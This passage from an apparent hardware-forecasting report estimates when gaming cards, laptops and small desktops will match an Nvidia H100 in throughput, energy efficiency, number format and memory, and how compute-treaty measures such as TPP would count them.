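RTX Spark has a later parity date than the laptop 5090 because it came out a year and a half later with only 10 percent more throughput. With a doubling time of 2.3 years, throughput would have grown by about 60 percent in that time. This is one comparison between two different kinds of chip, but it does not support the earlier parity dates.

Product cycles could add more time. Suppose gaming laptops follow desktop cards by about two months, as they did in 2025, and new desktop generations arrive in mid-2028 and every two years after that. At 2.3 years per doubling, the 2032 laptop generation would be the first to match the H100. At 3.1 years per doubling, the 2034 generation would reach about 930 TFLOP/s, 6 percent short of the H100, so the first match would come in 2036.

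### What cooling allows

Power gives a second way to estimate the date. All the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and a laptop has little room for fans and metal to remove it. A laptop that can cool P watts matches the H100 only if its chip delivers

989 / P TFLOP/s per watt

A large gaming laptop running at 150 watts needs 6.6 TFLOP/s per watt to match the H100, and a slimmer one running at 60 watts needs 16.5. The H100 delivers 1.4 at 700 watts. The laptop 5090 delivers 0.76 by its rating, and the M5 Max delivers about 0.88 if its GPU draws the 80 watts that Weinbach saw in short bursts.

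Even specialised chips are far less efficient than a 150-watt laptop would need to match an H100. The most efficient accelerator in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) was MTIA, a Meta data-centre chip that delivers up to 2.1 TFLOP/s per watt. At that efficiency, the laptop would deliver about 315 TFLOP/s, a third of an H100's performance.

How quickly efficiency improves is less clear than that title suggests. Growth of 40 percent a year would double efficiency every 2.1 years, but Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 repeats the 40 percent and gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29 percent a year. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found doubling times of 3.0 years for machine-learning chips and 2.7 years for GPUs in general, measured in 32-bit arithmetic.

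Recent data-centre chips have improved at closer to the slower rates. Nvidia's 2024 B200 delivers about 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt, based on the 2,200 TFLOP/s in Epoch AI's data and a power of roughly 1,000 watts. That is 56 percent more than the H100 delivered two years earlier, equivalent to doubling every 3.1 years.

The following dates are based on doubling times of 2.1 and 3.0 years, counted from the end of 2024 for the B200 and from release for the laptop chips.

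| Starting point | TFLOP/s per watt | 150-watt laptop | 60-watt laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.2 | spring 2028 to autumn 2029 | end of 2030 to autumn 2033 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop | 0.76 | autumn 2031 to summer 2034 | spring 2034 to summer 2038 |
| M5 Max | 0.88 | spring 2032 to end of 2034 | end of 2034 to end of 2038 |

The B200 row is several years earlier because it assumes that someone will put the most efficient data-centre technology into a laptop. Matching an H100 takes about 90 percent of one of the B200's two very large dies, and a laptop with that much silicon would be very expensive. Nvidia would probably also have to lift the GeForce limit on 32-bit sums, which accounts for most of the laptop 5090's deficit. Without that limit, the laptop 5090 would deliver 1.2 to 1.5 TFLOP/s per watt, about the same as the H100. The row is best read as the earliest date at which a laptop that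 matches the H100 could be cooled.

Starting from the laptop 5090 gives dates much closer to those from the throughput trend. At a fixed 150 watts, a chip needs the same 3.12 doublings whether one counts speed or speed per watt, so the two methods are not fully independent and differ only in the doubling time. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, speed doubled every 2.3 years and speed per watt every 2.7 to 3.0 years, so chips gained part of their speed by drawing more power, which laptops have little room to do. Assuming the laptop 5090's full 175 watts would make the dates only about half a year earlier.

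For laptops, a doubling time of 2.7 to 3.0 years is more suitable than 2.3. At that rate, a 150-watt gaming laptop would match the H100 between autumn 2033 and summer 2034 by the chip's rating, or about a year later at its listed clock speed. At the 3.1-year doubling time of Nvidia's 300-watt professional cards, it would match the H100 in late 2034. A reasonable central estimate is 2034 for the best gaming laptops and about 2037 for 60-watt machines. The second date is especially uncertain because physical limits on transistors may have slowed progress by then.

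Power ratings add some uncertainty. Epoch AI warns against using a chip's thermal rating for exact comparisons, because it describes the heat the cooling must handle, not the chip's average power use. Some figures here also cover the whole chip while others cover only the GPU, and Apple's reflect a short peak.

### The typical laptop

Few people own machines like those above. RTX Spark laptops started at $2,599 at launch, and Tom's Guide lists one at $6,499. The cheaper models in Nvidia's table better represent ordinary gaming laptops. The RTX 5060 Laptop, rated at 572 AI TOPS, has about 36 TFLOP/s in the base case, and the RTX 5050 Laptop, rated at 440 AI TOPS, has 27.5 TFLOP/s.

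Most laptops for office work or study have integrated graphics instead of a discrete GPU. Apple's standard M5, a fairly strong example, has about 16 TFLOP/s in its graphics cores. A typical new laptop therefore probably has 15 to 35 TFLOP/s, making it roughly 30 to 65 times slower than an H100.

If performance doubles every 2.3 years, successors to the RTX 5060 Laptop would match the H100 in 2036 and successors to the M5 in 2039. If it doubles every 3.1 years, the dates are 2040 and 2044. Cooling limits imply similar dates. To match the H100, a thin laptop that can remove 25 watts of heat would need a chip that delivers about 40 TFLOP/s per watt, 28 times the H100's efficiency. Successors to the M5 Max would reach that efficiency between 2037 and 2042 if efficiency kept doubling every 2.1 to 3.0 years.

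Laptops already in use are slower still. Apple's original M1 chip, from 2020, has a GPU rated at 2.6 TFLOP/s, so an H100 is 380 times as fast. The treaty's co-author guessed that an H100 would be 3 to 300 times as fast as most laptops. It is about 8 times as fast as the best laptop, so the low end of his range was too favourable to laptops, but the high end was a good guess.

These figures cannot show which laptop is typical, because specification tables list the models on sale but not how many people buy them. If gaming laptops made up most sales, the typical new machine would be closer to 36 TFLOP/s than to 16, and would reach parity about three years earlier. Age matters about as much, because if half of all laptops in use are more than three years old, the median machine in use reaches parity about three years after the median new one. Resolving either uncertainty would require sales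 figures by model and a survey of the laptops people own.

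## How the choice of number format moves the dates

The RTX 5090 has 21, 42 or 85 percent of an H100's throughput, depending on the number format and how many bits the chips keep in their sums. If throughput doubles every 2.3 years, gaming cards would match the H100 in spring 2030, late 2027 or late summer 2025, respectively. All three shares are correct and come from Nvidia's dense ratings. The lowest is the best guide to what the card can do in training, and the middle one is relevant to any rule written in terms of TPP.

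### Six comparisons of the same two chips

Nvidia's white paper on the 50 series rates the 5090 separately for 16-bit and 32-bit sums. The H100 runs at the same speed with either, according to its white paper. The H100 paper's figures are preliminary and rounded to 1,000 and 2,000, so the table below uses the final ratings from Nvidia's product page, halved to remove the speedup from sparsity. Rates are in TFLOP/s except in the TPP row.

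| Comparison | RTX 5090 | H100 | Share | Parity at 2.3 years | Parity at 3.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 32-bit sums (base case) | 209.5 | 989 | 0.21 | spring 2030 | beginning of 2032 |
| 16-bit, 16-bit sums | 419 | 989 | 0.42 | late 2027 | end of 2028 |
| 8-bit, 32-bit sums | 419 | 1,979 | 0.21 | spring 2030 | beginning of 2032 |
| 8-bit, 16-bit sums | 838 | 1,979 | 0.42 | late 2027 | end of 2028 |
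| Highest TPP | 6,704 | 15,824 | 0.42 | late 2027 | end of 2028 |
| 4-bit against the H100's 8-bit | 1,676 | 1,979 | 0.85 | late summer 2025 | autumn 2025 |

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of both chips, so the 5090's share of the H100's speed stays the same. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit sums doubles that share, because only the 5090 speeds up. The last row compares the 5090 in 4 bits with the H100 in 8 bits, because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic and 8 bits is its fastest format.

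The dates in the last row have passed without a gaming card reaching parity, because Nvidia released no new flagship. The next flagship would need to be only 18 percent faster than the 5090, so parity in this comparison would come with its launch, probably in mid-2028.

To match the H100 on TPP, the 2028 flagship would need 2.36 times the 5090's score. It would fall 2 percent short if it repeated the 4090's gain over its predecessor, and 9 percent short if TPP doubled every 3.1 years. In either case, the following generation would reach parity in mid-2030, two years before the base case's central estimate. If TPP doubled every 2.3 years, the 2028 card would match the H100.

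On general-purpose 32-bit arithmetic, gaming cards matched the H100 in October 2022 with the RTX 4090, which delivers 82.6 TFLOP/s against the H100's 67. This comparison is a poor guide for AI, which relies on the matrix circuits.

### Sparse figures against dense ones

Using a sparse rating on only one side of the comparison produces wrong dates. NVIDIA advertises 3,352 AI TOPS on its *GeForce RTX 5090* product page. Dividing that by the H100's 989 makes one gaming card equal to 3.4 H100s, and the parity formula then puts parity in early 2021, before the H100 existed.

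The advertised figure is 16 times the base-case rate. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two, and using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of two arises because the 5090 can keep 32-bit sums at full speed in 4-bit arithmetic but only at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

The 5090's specifications list 419 for three different rates: dense 16-bit with 16-bit sums, dense 8-bit with 32-bit sums, and sparse 16-bit with 32-bit sums. Dividing the sparse 419 by the H100's dense 989 is a smaller error but harder to notice, because the resulting share, 0.42, happens to equal the correct share on TPP.

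It is just as easy to make the opposite error and compare a sparse H100 rate with a dense 5090 rate, because the H100's product page lists its sparse 16-bit rate of 1,979 teraflops. Dividing the 5090's dense 209.5 teraflops by that figure gives a share of 0.11 and a parity date of mid-2032 or early 2035. Using sparse figures for both chips gives the correct share, because sparsity doubles both rates.

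### The half-speed limit on GeForce cards

*Accumulation precision*, the number of bits used to store a calculation's running total, accounts for almost half of the doublings that separate the 5090 from the H100. According to *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Tensor Cores can generally keep this total in either 16 or 32 bits when doing 16-bit work. GeForce cards run twice as fast with the 16-bit total.

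The number format used for sums makes no difference on Nvidia's professional cards. Nvidia's white paper shows that these cards use the same chips as the GeForce flagships and run at full speed with either format.

| Chip | GeForce card | With 16-bit sums | With 32-bit sums | Professional card | With either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA102 | RTX 3090 | 142.3 | 71.2 | RTX A6000 | 154.8 |
| AD102 | RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 165.2 | RTX 6000 Ada | 364 |
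| GB202 | RTX 5090 | 419 | 209.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 |

Dividing each card's rating by its number of Tensor Cores and its clock speed isolates the effect of the limit. Each Tensor Core in the RTX PRO 6000 performs 256 operations per cycle with either 16-bit or 32-bit sums. Each one in the 5090 performs 256 with 16-bit sums but 128 with 32-bit sums. In the base case, the RTX PRO 6000 is 2.4 times as fast as the 5090. A factor of 1.2 comes from its additional active cores and faster clock, and the remaining factor of two comes from the limit on the 5090.

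Manufacturing defects are not a plausible cause of the halved speed, because they would not slow every remaining core on every GeForce card in the white paper by exactly the same factor. Makers usually deal with defects by switching off whole cores, and the 5090 has 680 active Tensor Cores out of the 768 on a complete chip.

A commercial motive explains the limit better. IAPS argued that makers want consumer cards to be less useful for large AI workloads, and the limit does that while barely affecting games. It slows the arithmetic traditionally used for training but leaves 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia promotes for image generation and graphics, at full speed.

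If Nvidia dropped the limit, the base-case dates for gaming cards would move to those in the TPP row, which are late 2027, or the end of 2028 on a smooth curve. That is 2.3 to 3.1 years earlier, without any engineering progress. Nvidia could drop the limit in any new generation. If it enforces the limit in firmware rather than in silicon, it could also speed up cards that people already own.

Nvidia has a good reason to keep the limit on the 5090, since a full-speed 5090 would have 83 percent of the RTX PRO 6000's base-case throughput and would compete with it. Serious competition might lead Nvidia to lift the limit, which would double the 5090's throughput without a new chip design. AMD's RX 9070 XT already nearly matches the 5090 in the base case at a much lower launch price. Still, Nvidia has kept the same limit for three generations and will probably keep it in the next.

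### Why fewer bits give more operations

A chip moves numbers to its arithmetic circuits over data paths of fixed width. A path that delivers sixteen 16-bit numbers per cycle can instead deliver thirty-two 8-bit numbers.

The multipliers also get smaller. A simple binary multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. An FP16 number has 11 significant digits (ten stored and one implied), which makes 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. The more precise of the two FP8 formats has four, which makes 16. On this count alone, a designer could fit more than seven FP8 multipliers into the space of one FP16 multiplier.

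Halving the number of bits per input only about doubles throughput, because the data paths deliver twice as many numbers and the adders don't shrink with the inputs if the sums stay at 32 bits. The H100 reaches 494.5 TFLOP/s in TF32, 989 in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8.

With 32-bit sums, the 5090's speed rises from 419 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic to 1,676 in 4-bit, a factor of four instead of the usual two. The shorter format doubles the speed, and the removal of the half-speed limit in 4-bit doubles it again. A trend line through those two ratings would therefore overstate the gain from the shorter format by a factor of two.

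Programs also gain less speed from shorter formats than the cards' ratings would imply. In a test that Nvidia describes in its paper on the professional cards, an RTX PRO 6000 took just over 7 seconds to generate images with the FLUX.dev model in a 16-bit format and 3.3 seconds in FP4. The program ran slightly more than twice as fast in FP4, although the card's rated speed is four times as high. Part of the work presumably stayed in longer formats or had to wait for data from memory.

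### Training with shorter numbers

The base case assumes that people train models in 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit sums. Nvidia's history of Tensor Cores lists this combination, "FP16 with FP32 accumulation for training", as the mode of the first generation, Volta. The 5090's faster rate with 16-bit sums doesn't exist for BF16, a common training format with a wider range of values than FP16. Nvidia rates the card in BF16 only with 32-bit sums, at 209.5 TFLOP/s.

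Training in 8 bits has since become practical. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model mostly in FP8. Its technical report from December 2024 compares FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models of about 16 and 230 billion parameters. The training loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.25 percent between the two formats.

DeepSeek also ran into the accumulation problem. It found that its H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept only about 14 bits of precision in their FP8 sums, so it moved the partial sums into full 32-bit storage at short intervals. Low-precision sums are therefore usable in training, but they need extra steps that slow it somewhat, and a GeForce card that relied on them would not get the full benefit of its higher rated speed.

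The success of FP8 has little effect on the parity date. With 32-bit sums, the 5090 has 21 percent of the H100's speed in both FP8 and FP16, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training speeds up both cards by the same factor.

Training in 4 bits would change the comparison, but there is less evidence that it works. In September 2025, Nvidia's researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text), mostly in FP4. Its loss stayed within about 1 percent of that of an FP8 run for most of the training and ended roughly 1.5 percent higher. The result is encouraging, but Nvidia sells 4-bit hardware, and the model was much smaller than DeepSeek's.

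Such runs also keep the most sensitive parts of the model in longer formats, which hurts a GeForce card more than an H100. If a fraction f of the operations runs at speed B and the rest at speed A, the overall speed is

1 / ((1 − f) / A + f / B)

Suppose that a tenth of the operations stay in 16 bits with 32-bit sums. The 5090 then averages 986 TFLOP/s, because it runs that tenth at 209.5 TFLOP/s and the rest at 1,676. The H100 averages 1,799, running the same tenth at its 16-bit rate and the rest at its 8-bit rate. The 5090 drops from 85 percent of the H100's speed to 55 percent, because it spends almost half its time on the 16-bit tenth. Gaming cards would then match the H100 in early 2027 if their speed doubles every 2.3 years, or in autumn 2027 if it doubles every 3.1 years.

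Even if 4-bit training succeeds, the 5090 would come close to an H100 only if the training needed very little 16-bit arithmetic. Without the GeForce limit, the card would average about 1,290 TFLOP/s on the same mixture of 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, or 72 percent of the H100's speed.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of its numbers in bits, so a chip that doubles its speed whenever the length halves gets the same score in every format. The RTX PRO 6000, for example, scores 8,061 at 16, 8 and 4 bits. This is convenient for regulators, because they cannot know which format a buyer will use, and a maker cannot change the score by choosing which format to advertise.

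The TPP formula does not measure how useful an operation is. If a model trains equally well in FP8 and FP16, an FP8 operation is as useful as an FP16 operation but counts half as much towards TPP. If 4-bit training turned out to fail on large models, a chip's 4-bit speed would still count towards its TPP.

TPP also ignores the GeForce limit, because it takes the highest score from any rate. The 5090 scores only 3,352 with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit sums, but 6,704 with 16-bit sums. (The first number equals the advertised AI TOPS by coincidence, since both are 16 times the base-case rate.)

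Using TPP changes the ranking of devices as well as their dates. The laptop version of the 5090 has a rated TPP of 3,648, against about 2,000 for the RTX Spark, although the Spark is slightly faster in the base case. On TPP, gaming laptops would match the H100 in early 2030 or autumn 2031, compared with spring 2032 or late 2034 in the base case, while the Spark's dates would not move. Among desktop cards, AMD's RX 9070 XT has 93 percent of the 5090's base-case throughput, but its 16-bit rating gives it less than half of the 5090's TPP.

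Some data-centre chips gain too. The GPU in Nvidia's DGX Station delivers 15,000 TFLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic, which is six times its 16-bit rate rather than the four times that would leave its TPP unchanged. Its TPP is therefore 60,000, or 3.8 H100s, compared with 2.5 H100s in the base case.

If Nvidia had also halved the 5090's rates for 16-bit sums, 8-bit integers and 4-bit arithmetic, the card's TPP would be about 3,350, below the US export threshold of 4,800 from 2023, but its base-case throughput would still be 209.5 TFLOP/s. A TPP limit can therefore lead a company to slow down the formats that games and finished models use without slowing conventional training.

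### Which comparison to use

The base case is the right choice for estimating how much training a private owner could do, and FP8 with 32-bit sums gives the same answer. The 4-bit comparison will become relevant to training if results like Nvidia's hold up on larger models, but the calculation should still include any work that remains in 16 bits.

For running finished models, shorter formats are much easier to justify. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress a model's weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, including one that can do this for a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours. Compressing the weights mostly saves memory, though. A chip can store a weight in 4 bits, expand it to 16 and multiply at its 16-bit speed.

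To use 4-bit arithmetic, the chip must also shorten the data passing through the model, which is harder. Patel and Singh report that in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few channels carry values around a hundred times larger than typical ones. If a simple 8-bit scale must cover those values, the ordinary ones lose most of their precision. Newer methods keep the extreme values in a longer format or rescale them first. The share of 0.85 is therefore an upper figure, for a model that runs entirely in 4-bit arithmetic on a task where memory doesn't limit the card's speed.

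The right measure for predicting which devices a law would cover is the one written into the law. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent both by 16-bit throughput and by TPP. The two measures agree for an H100, but a 5090 counts as 0.21 H100s by 16-bit throughput with 32-bit sums and as 0.42 by TPP. A treaty would have to specify which measure applies, because the choice moves the date for gaming cards by two or three years.

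Only the 4-bit comparison would much change the date for professional cards. The RTX PRO 6000 has 51 percent of an H100's throughput in the base case, in FP8 and on TPP. In 4 bits it delivers 2,015 TFLOP/s, against the H100's 1,979 in 8 bits, so by that measure it reached parity when it came out in March 2025.

### Gains that will not repeat

Shorter number formats produced much of the rapid growth in advertised AI speed, but they cannot keep doing so. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated from limited data that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on matrix circuits made chips about ten times faster. At 2.3 years per doubling, a tenfold gain equals 7.6 years of normal progress.

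Halving the bits accounted for only about a factor of two of this. Most of the rest came from the matrix circuits, which the 5090 already has, and from related changes such as dedicated instructions and less buffering of data.

Moving to 8-bit and then 4-bit formats increased speed less than moving from 32 bits to 16 did. Compared with 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, Epoch AI found average speedups of about 8 times for 16-bit matrix operations, 13 times for 8-bit and 18 times for 4-bit. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore added about 63 percent to the speed on average, and going from 8 to 4 about 38 percent. These figures are rough because not every chip supports every format, but they give no reason to expect a larger gain from the next halving.

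A new number format can inflate the apparent progress of a single GPU generation. Nvidia claimed that the H100 had about six times the peak throughput of its predecessor, the A100. It attributed a factor of 1.22 to more processor blocks, 2 to faster Tensor Cores, 2 to the new FP8 format and about 1.3 to higher clock speeds. Without FP8, the gain is about threefold.

Slides from NVIDIA (2025) show that the Tensor Cores in its gaming chips also moved to shorter formats, from FP16 in the Turing generation to FP8 in Ada and FP4 in Blackwell. Throughput in each card's shortest floating-point format rose from 142.3 TFLOP/s on the 3090 to 1,676 TFLOP/s on the 5090, a factor of 11.8 in a little over four years, or a doubling every 1.2 years. With the format held constant, throughput rose by a factor of 2.9, doubling every 2.8 years.

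Applying the 1.2-year rate to the 5090's base-case gap would put parity in autumn 2027. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the same error in "Huang's law", a claim about the growth of GPU speed named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The law mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, which by their account makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found. They consider it implausible that such gains could continue.

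The industry has gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers in three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. A 4-bit number can take 16 different values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Even if models could be trained with 1-bit numbers, the two remaining halvings would bring roughly a fourfold gain in speed, and no further halving would be possible.

Nvidia may already have stopped shortening its formats. The preliminary specifications on its Tensor Core page list a 4-bit format as the shortest for both Rubin and the previous generation, Blackwell. If the next gaming flagship did add a 2-bit format, its advertised speed could double again with no change in its TPP or base-case throughput.

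## How memory requirements move the dates

A DGX Spark has more memory than an H100 but only a twelfth of its memory bandwidth. If matching the H100's memory is enough, the Spark reached parity when it went on sale in October 2025. If bandwidth must match too, its successors may not reach parity until about 2040. Gaming cards are more balanced, so a memory requirement changes their dates much less.

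### What capacity and bandwidth limit

Capacity determines which models a device can hold. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, needs 16 GB for its weights at two bytes each, and a device that only runs the model needs little else. Training it takes far more. In a common set-up, each parameter needs 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next correction
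- 12 bytes for the optimizer state, which consists of a 32-bit copy of the weight and two 32-bit running averages of past gradients

Training an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 128 GB, plus memory for intermediate results. The same model can run on a 32 GB gaming card but is too large to train on one 80 GB H100. By this count, an H100 can train a model of about 5 billion parameters on its own, and an RTX 5090 can train one of about 2 billion.

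Developers can work around these limits, but doing so takes extra time. Epoch AI notes that they usually split a large model across several chips and can save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

Running a model also takes more than the weights when the text is long. The device keeps a cache of data about every token so far, and Patel and Singh give its size in 16-bit numbers as

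cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.5 GB at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the weights and cache together take 33.2 GB, slightly more memory than a 5090 has.

Shorter number formats greatly reduce the memory a model needs. Comparing models released up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single 5090 could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest had about 33 billion parameters, which would take 66 GB in 16 bits but about 17 GB in 4 bits. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

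When a device writes text for a single user, bandwidth sets the limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / size of the weights

An H100 can run Llama 3 8B in 16 bits at up to 209 tokens per second, compared with 112 on a 5090 and 17 on a DGX Spark.

Training depends much less on bandwidth, because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads a weight. If a Spark trained this model on batches of 100,000 tokens, the arithmetic for each batch would take 77 seconds, assuming about six operations per parameter per token and half the rated speed. Reading all 128 GB of memory and writing it back would take less than one second. Moving intermediate results adds to that, but memory capacity is still a better basis than bandwidth for a limit on training.

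### How fast memory has grown

In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of machine-learning chips each doubled about every four years, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic speed. The uncertainty ranges are 3 to 6 years for capacity and 3 to 5 years for bandwidth. For GPUs in general, capacity doubled every 3.04 years and bandwidth every 3.64 years.

Nvidia's gaming flagships fit the four-year rate well.

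| Card | Release | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 11 | 616 |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 24 | 936 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 | 1,792 |

Capacity and bandwidth both grew by a factor of 2.9 in 6.4 years, an average of one doubling every 4.1 years. But capacity more than doubled in the first step and has risen by only a third since 2020, while most of the bandwidth gain came with the 5090.

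A newer figure from Epoch AI is much higher, at 4.1-fold growth per year, but it covers the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022. That total rises mainly because companies buy more chips, so it cannot be used as a growth rate per device.

Individual data-centre chips have also gained memory faster than the 2023 study would suggest. The H200 has 76 percent more memory than the H100, according to Epoch AI. The B300 of 2025 has 288 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, which is 3.6 times the H100's capacity and 2.4 times its bandwidth after less than three years. Part of that increase comes from joining two dies, each with its own memory.

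These chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor over very wide data paths. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, HBM costs much more to produce than ordinary memory. AMD sold a gaming card with HBM for $699 in 2019, but current gaming cards use cheaper GDDR7 memory, and small desktops and laptops use low-power memory. Four years per doubling therefore remains the best rate for consumer devices.

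### When gaming cards reach 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s

The parity formula works for memory too, with the H100's capacity or bandwidth in place of its throughput. For the 5090, counting from January 2025, it gives

- capacity: 4 × log2(80 / 32) = 5.3 years, or spring 2030
- bandwidth: 4 × log2(3.35 / 1.79) = 3.6 years, or autumn 2028

With Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, these dates range from early 2029 to the beginning of 2033 for memory capacity, and from autumn 2027 to summer 2029 for memory bandwidth.

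The bandwidth date is probably too early. The 5090 has 16 memory chips, each supplying 112 GB/s. To match the H100 with the same number of chips, a card would need 209 GB/s from each, but the GDDR7 standard allows at most 192, which is 8 percent too little. Unless Nvidia adds more chips or switches to another type of memory, the flagship expected in mid-2028 will fall short, and the generation after it, around mid-2030, would be the first to match the H100.

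Capacity depends more on what Nvidia chooses to sell. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same graphics chip as the 5090 and has 96 GB of memory, in 32 chips of 3 GB each on both sides of its board. A gaming card with the same arrangement could have passed 80 GB in 2025. Nvidia has the same commercial reason not to offer one as it has to slow down 32-bit sums.

### Machines with unified memory

Apple's Mac Studio passed the H100's 80 GB memory capacity in March 2022, the month Nvidia announced the H100. With the M1 Ultra chip, it could have up to 128 GB. The operating system and other programs share that memory, but a model using 80 GB would still leave them 48 GB.

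The DGX Spark also has 128 GB of memory, with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s. That bandwidth must double 3.6 times to match the H100's 3.35 TB/s. At four years per doubling, this would take 14.5 years, until spring 2040. Doubling times of three to five years give dates between 2036 and 2043.

The 2040 date applies to successors that keep the Spark's design. A small desktop with more memory channels could match the H100 considerably sooner. The Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra had 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth, three times the Spark's, and both machines started at $3,999 in 2025.

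The M5 Ultra would have about 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth from its two M5 Max chips, at 614 GB/s each, and its successors would match the H100's bandwidth in mid-2032. At the rate Apple's Ultra chips have improved, they would not match it until 2037. Their bandwidth rose from 800 GB/s in 2022 to this estimated 1.2 TB/s in 2026, a rate that doubles it every 7.3 years.

### Any one measure or all three

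Let p, c and b be a device's throughput, capacity and bandwidth as shares of an H100's. A rule that accepts any one measure counts the device as an H100 when

max(p, c, b) ≥ 1

and a rule that requires all three counts it when

min(p, c, b) ≥ 1

For the Spark, p is 0.13, c is 1.6 and b is 0.08, so one machine counts as 1.6 H100s under the first rule and less than a tenth of an H100 under the second.

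The next table gives the dates on smooth curves, with throughput doubling every 2.3 years and memory every four.

| Device and its successors | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | Any one | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | spring 2030 | autumn 2028 | spring 2030 | autumn 2028 | spring 2030 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | passed | autumn 2028 | mid-2027 | passed | autumn 2028 |
| DGX Station | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
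| DGX Spark | passed | spring 2040 | late summer 2032 | passed | spring 2040 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | passed | mid-2032 (estimate) | summer 2033 | passed | summer 2033 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop | spring 2032 | late 2032 | spring 2032 | spring 2032 | late 2032 |
| RTX Spark laptop | passed | 2041 | late summer 2033 | passed | 2041 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | passed | beginning of 2036 | around the start of 2035 | passed | beginning of 2036 |
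| Ordinary laptop, Apple M5 | early 2035 | 2043 | 2039 | early 2035 | 2043 |

The laptop 5090 has 24 GB of memory and 896 GB/s of bandwidth, while the ordinary M5 laptop starts at 16 GB and has 153 GB/s. The date for RTX Spark laptops assumes they have the same bandwidth as the desktop version of the chip.

The strict rule, which requires a match on all three measures, barely changes the date for gaming cards. On these curves, memory capacity is the last of their measures to reach the H100's level, only weeks after throughput. If throughput doubles every 3.1 years instead, it becomes the last. The choice of rule matters much more for unified-memory machines. A regulator who accepted any one measure would already treat some of them as H100s, but one who required all three would not treat the Spark's line that way until about 2040.

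Neither result seems right for a limit on training. Memory capacity alone is a poor measure of what a machine can compute. An ordinary desktop can hold 96 GB or more of standard DDR memory, which SemiAnalysis describes as dense and cheap but lacking bandwidth. A rule that counted this memory would cover computers without any graphics card, so it would at least have to specify memory that the AI processor can use directly. Requiring bandwidth would make the rule too narrow, because a Spark can train with little of it. The Spark would reach parity in late summer 2032 under a rule that required throughput and capacity, nearly eight years earlier than if the rule also required bandwidth.

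MIRI's draft agreement applies something close to the loose rule to whole clusters. It covers any cluster that exceeds the limit on either computing capacity or memory, and sets no limit on bandwidth.

Rules for single devices also don't account for what owners can do by combining different machines. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can have very different capabilities in different configurations. Its example is an Nvidia platform in which some GPUs do the arithmetic-heavy part of the work and others do the memory-heavy part. A private owner could similarly split the work of running a model between a fast gaming card and a large unified-memory machine, although neither would meet the strict rule on its own.

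### The memory shortage of 2026

AI companies' demand for HBM has made memory scarce for everyone else. HBM takes roughly three to four times as much silicon wafer area per bit as DDR5, the standard memory in current PCs, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). The wafer area used for one H100's 80 GB of HBM could have produced about 240 to 320 GB of DDR5.

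TrendForce (2026) estimated that demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew by more than 130 percent in 2025 and expected it to grow by more than 70 percent in 2026, nearly a fourfold increase in two years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, four chip designers increased their spending on components by $30 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase. The three companies that make most HBM also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and Epoch AI reports that AI demand drove up prices in all these industries in 2025.

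For household buyers, this has made machines with a lot of memory more expensive, as happened with the Mac Studio before Apple replaced it, and has kept some upgrades from arriving. Nvidia reportedly shelved the RTX 50 Super, a refresh of its current gaming series that was to use 3 GB memory chips instead of 2 GB ones. It had already used the 3 GB chips in the RTX PRO 6000 and the laptop 5090, but not in its desktop gaming cards.

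The RTX 5080 has 16 GB of memory. If memory doubles every four years, its successors would reach the H100's 80 GB in spring 2034. The Super version was rumoured to have 24 GB. If Nvidia had released it at the start of 2026, the same calculation would have given the beginning of 2033, so shelving it delays this tier by roughly 16 months.

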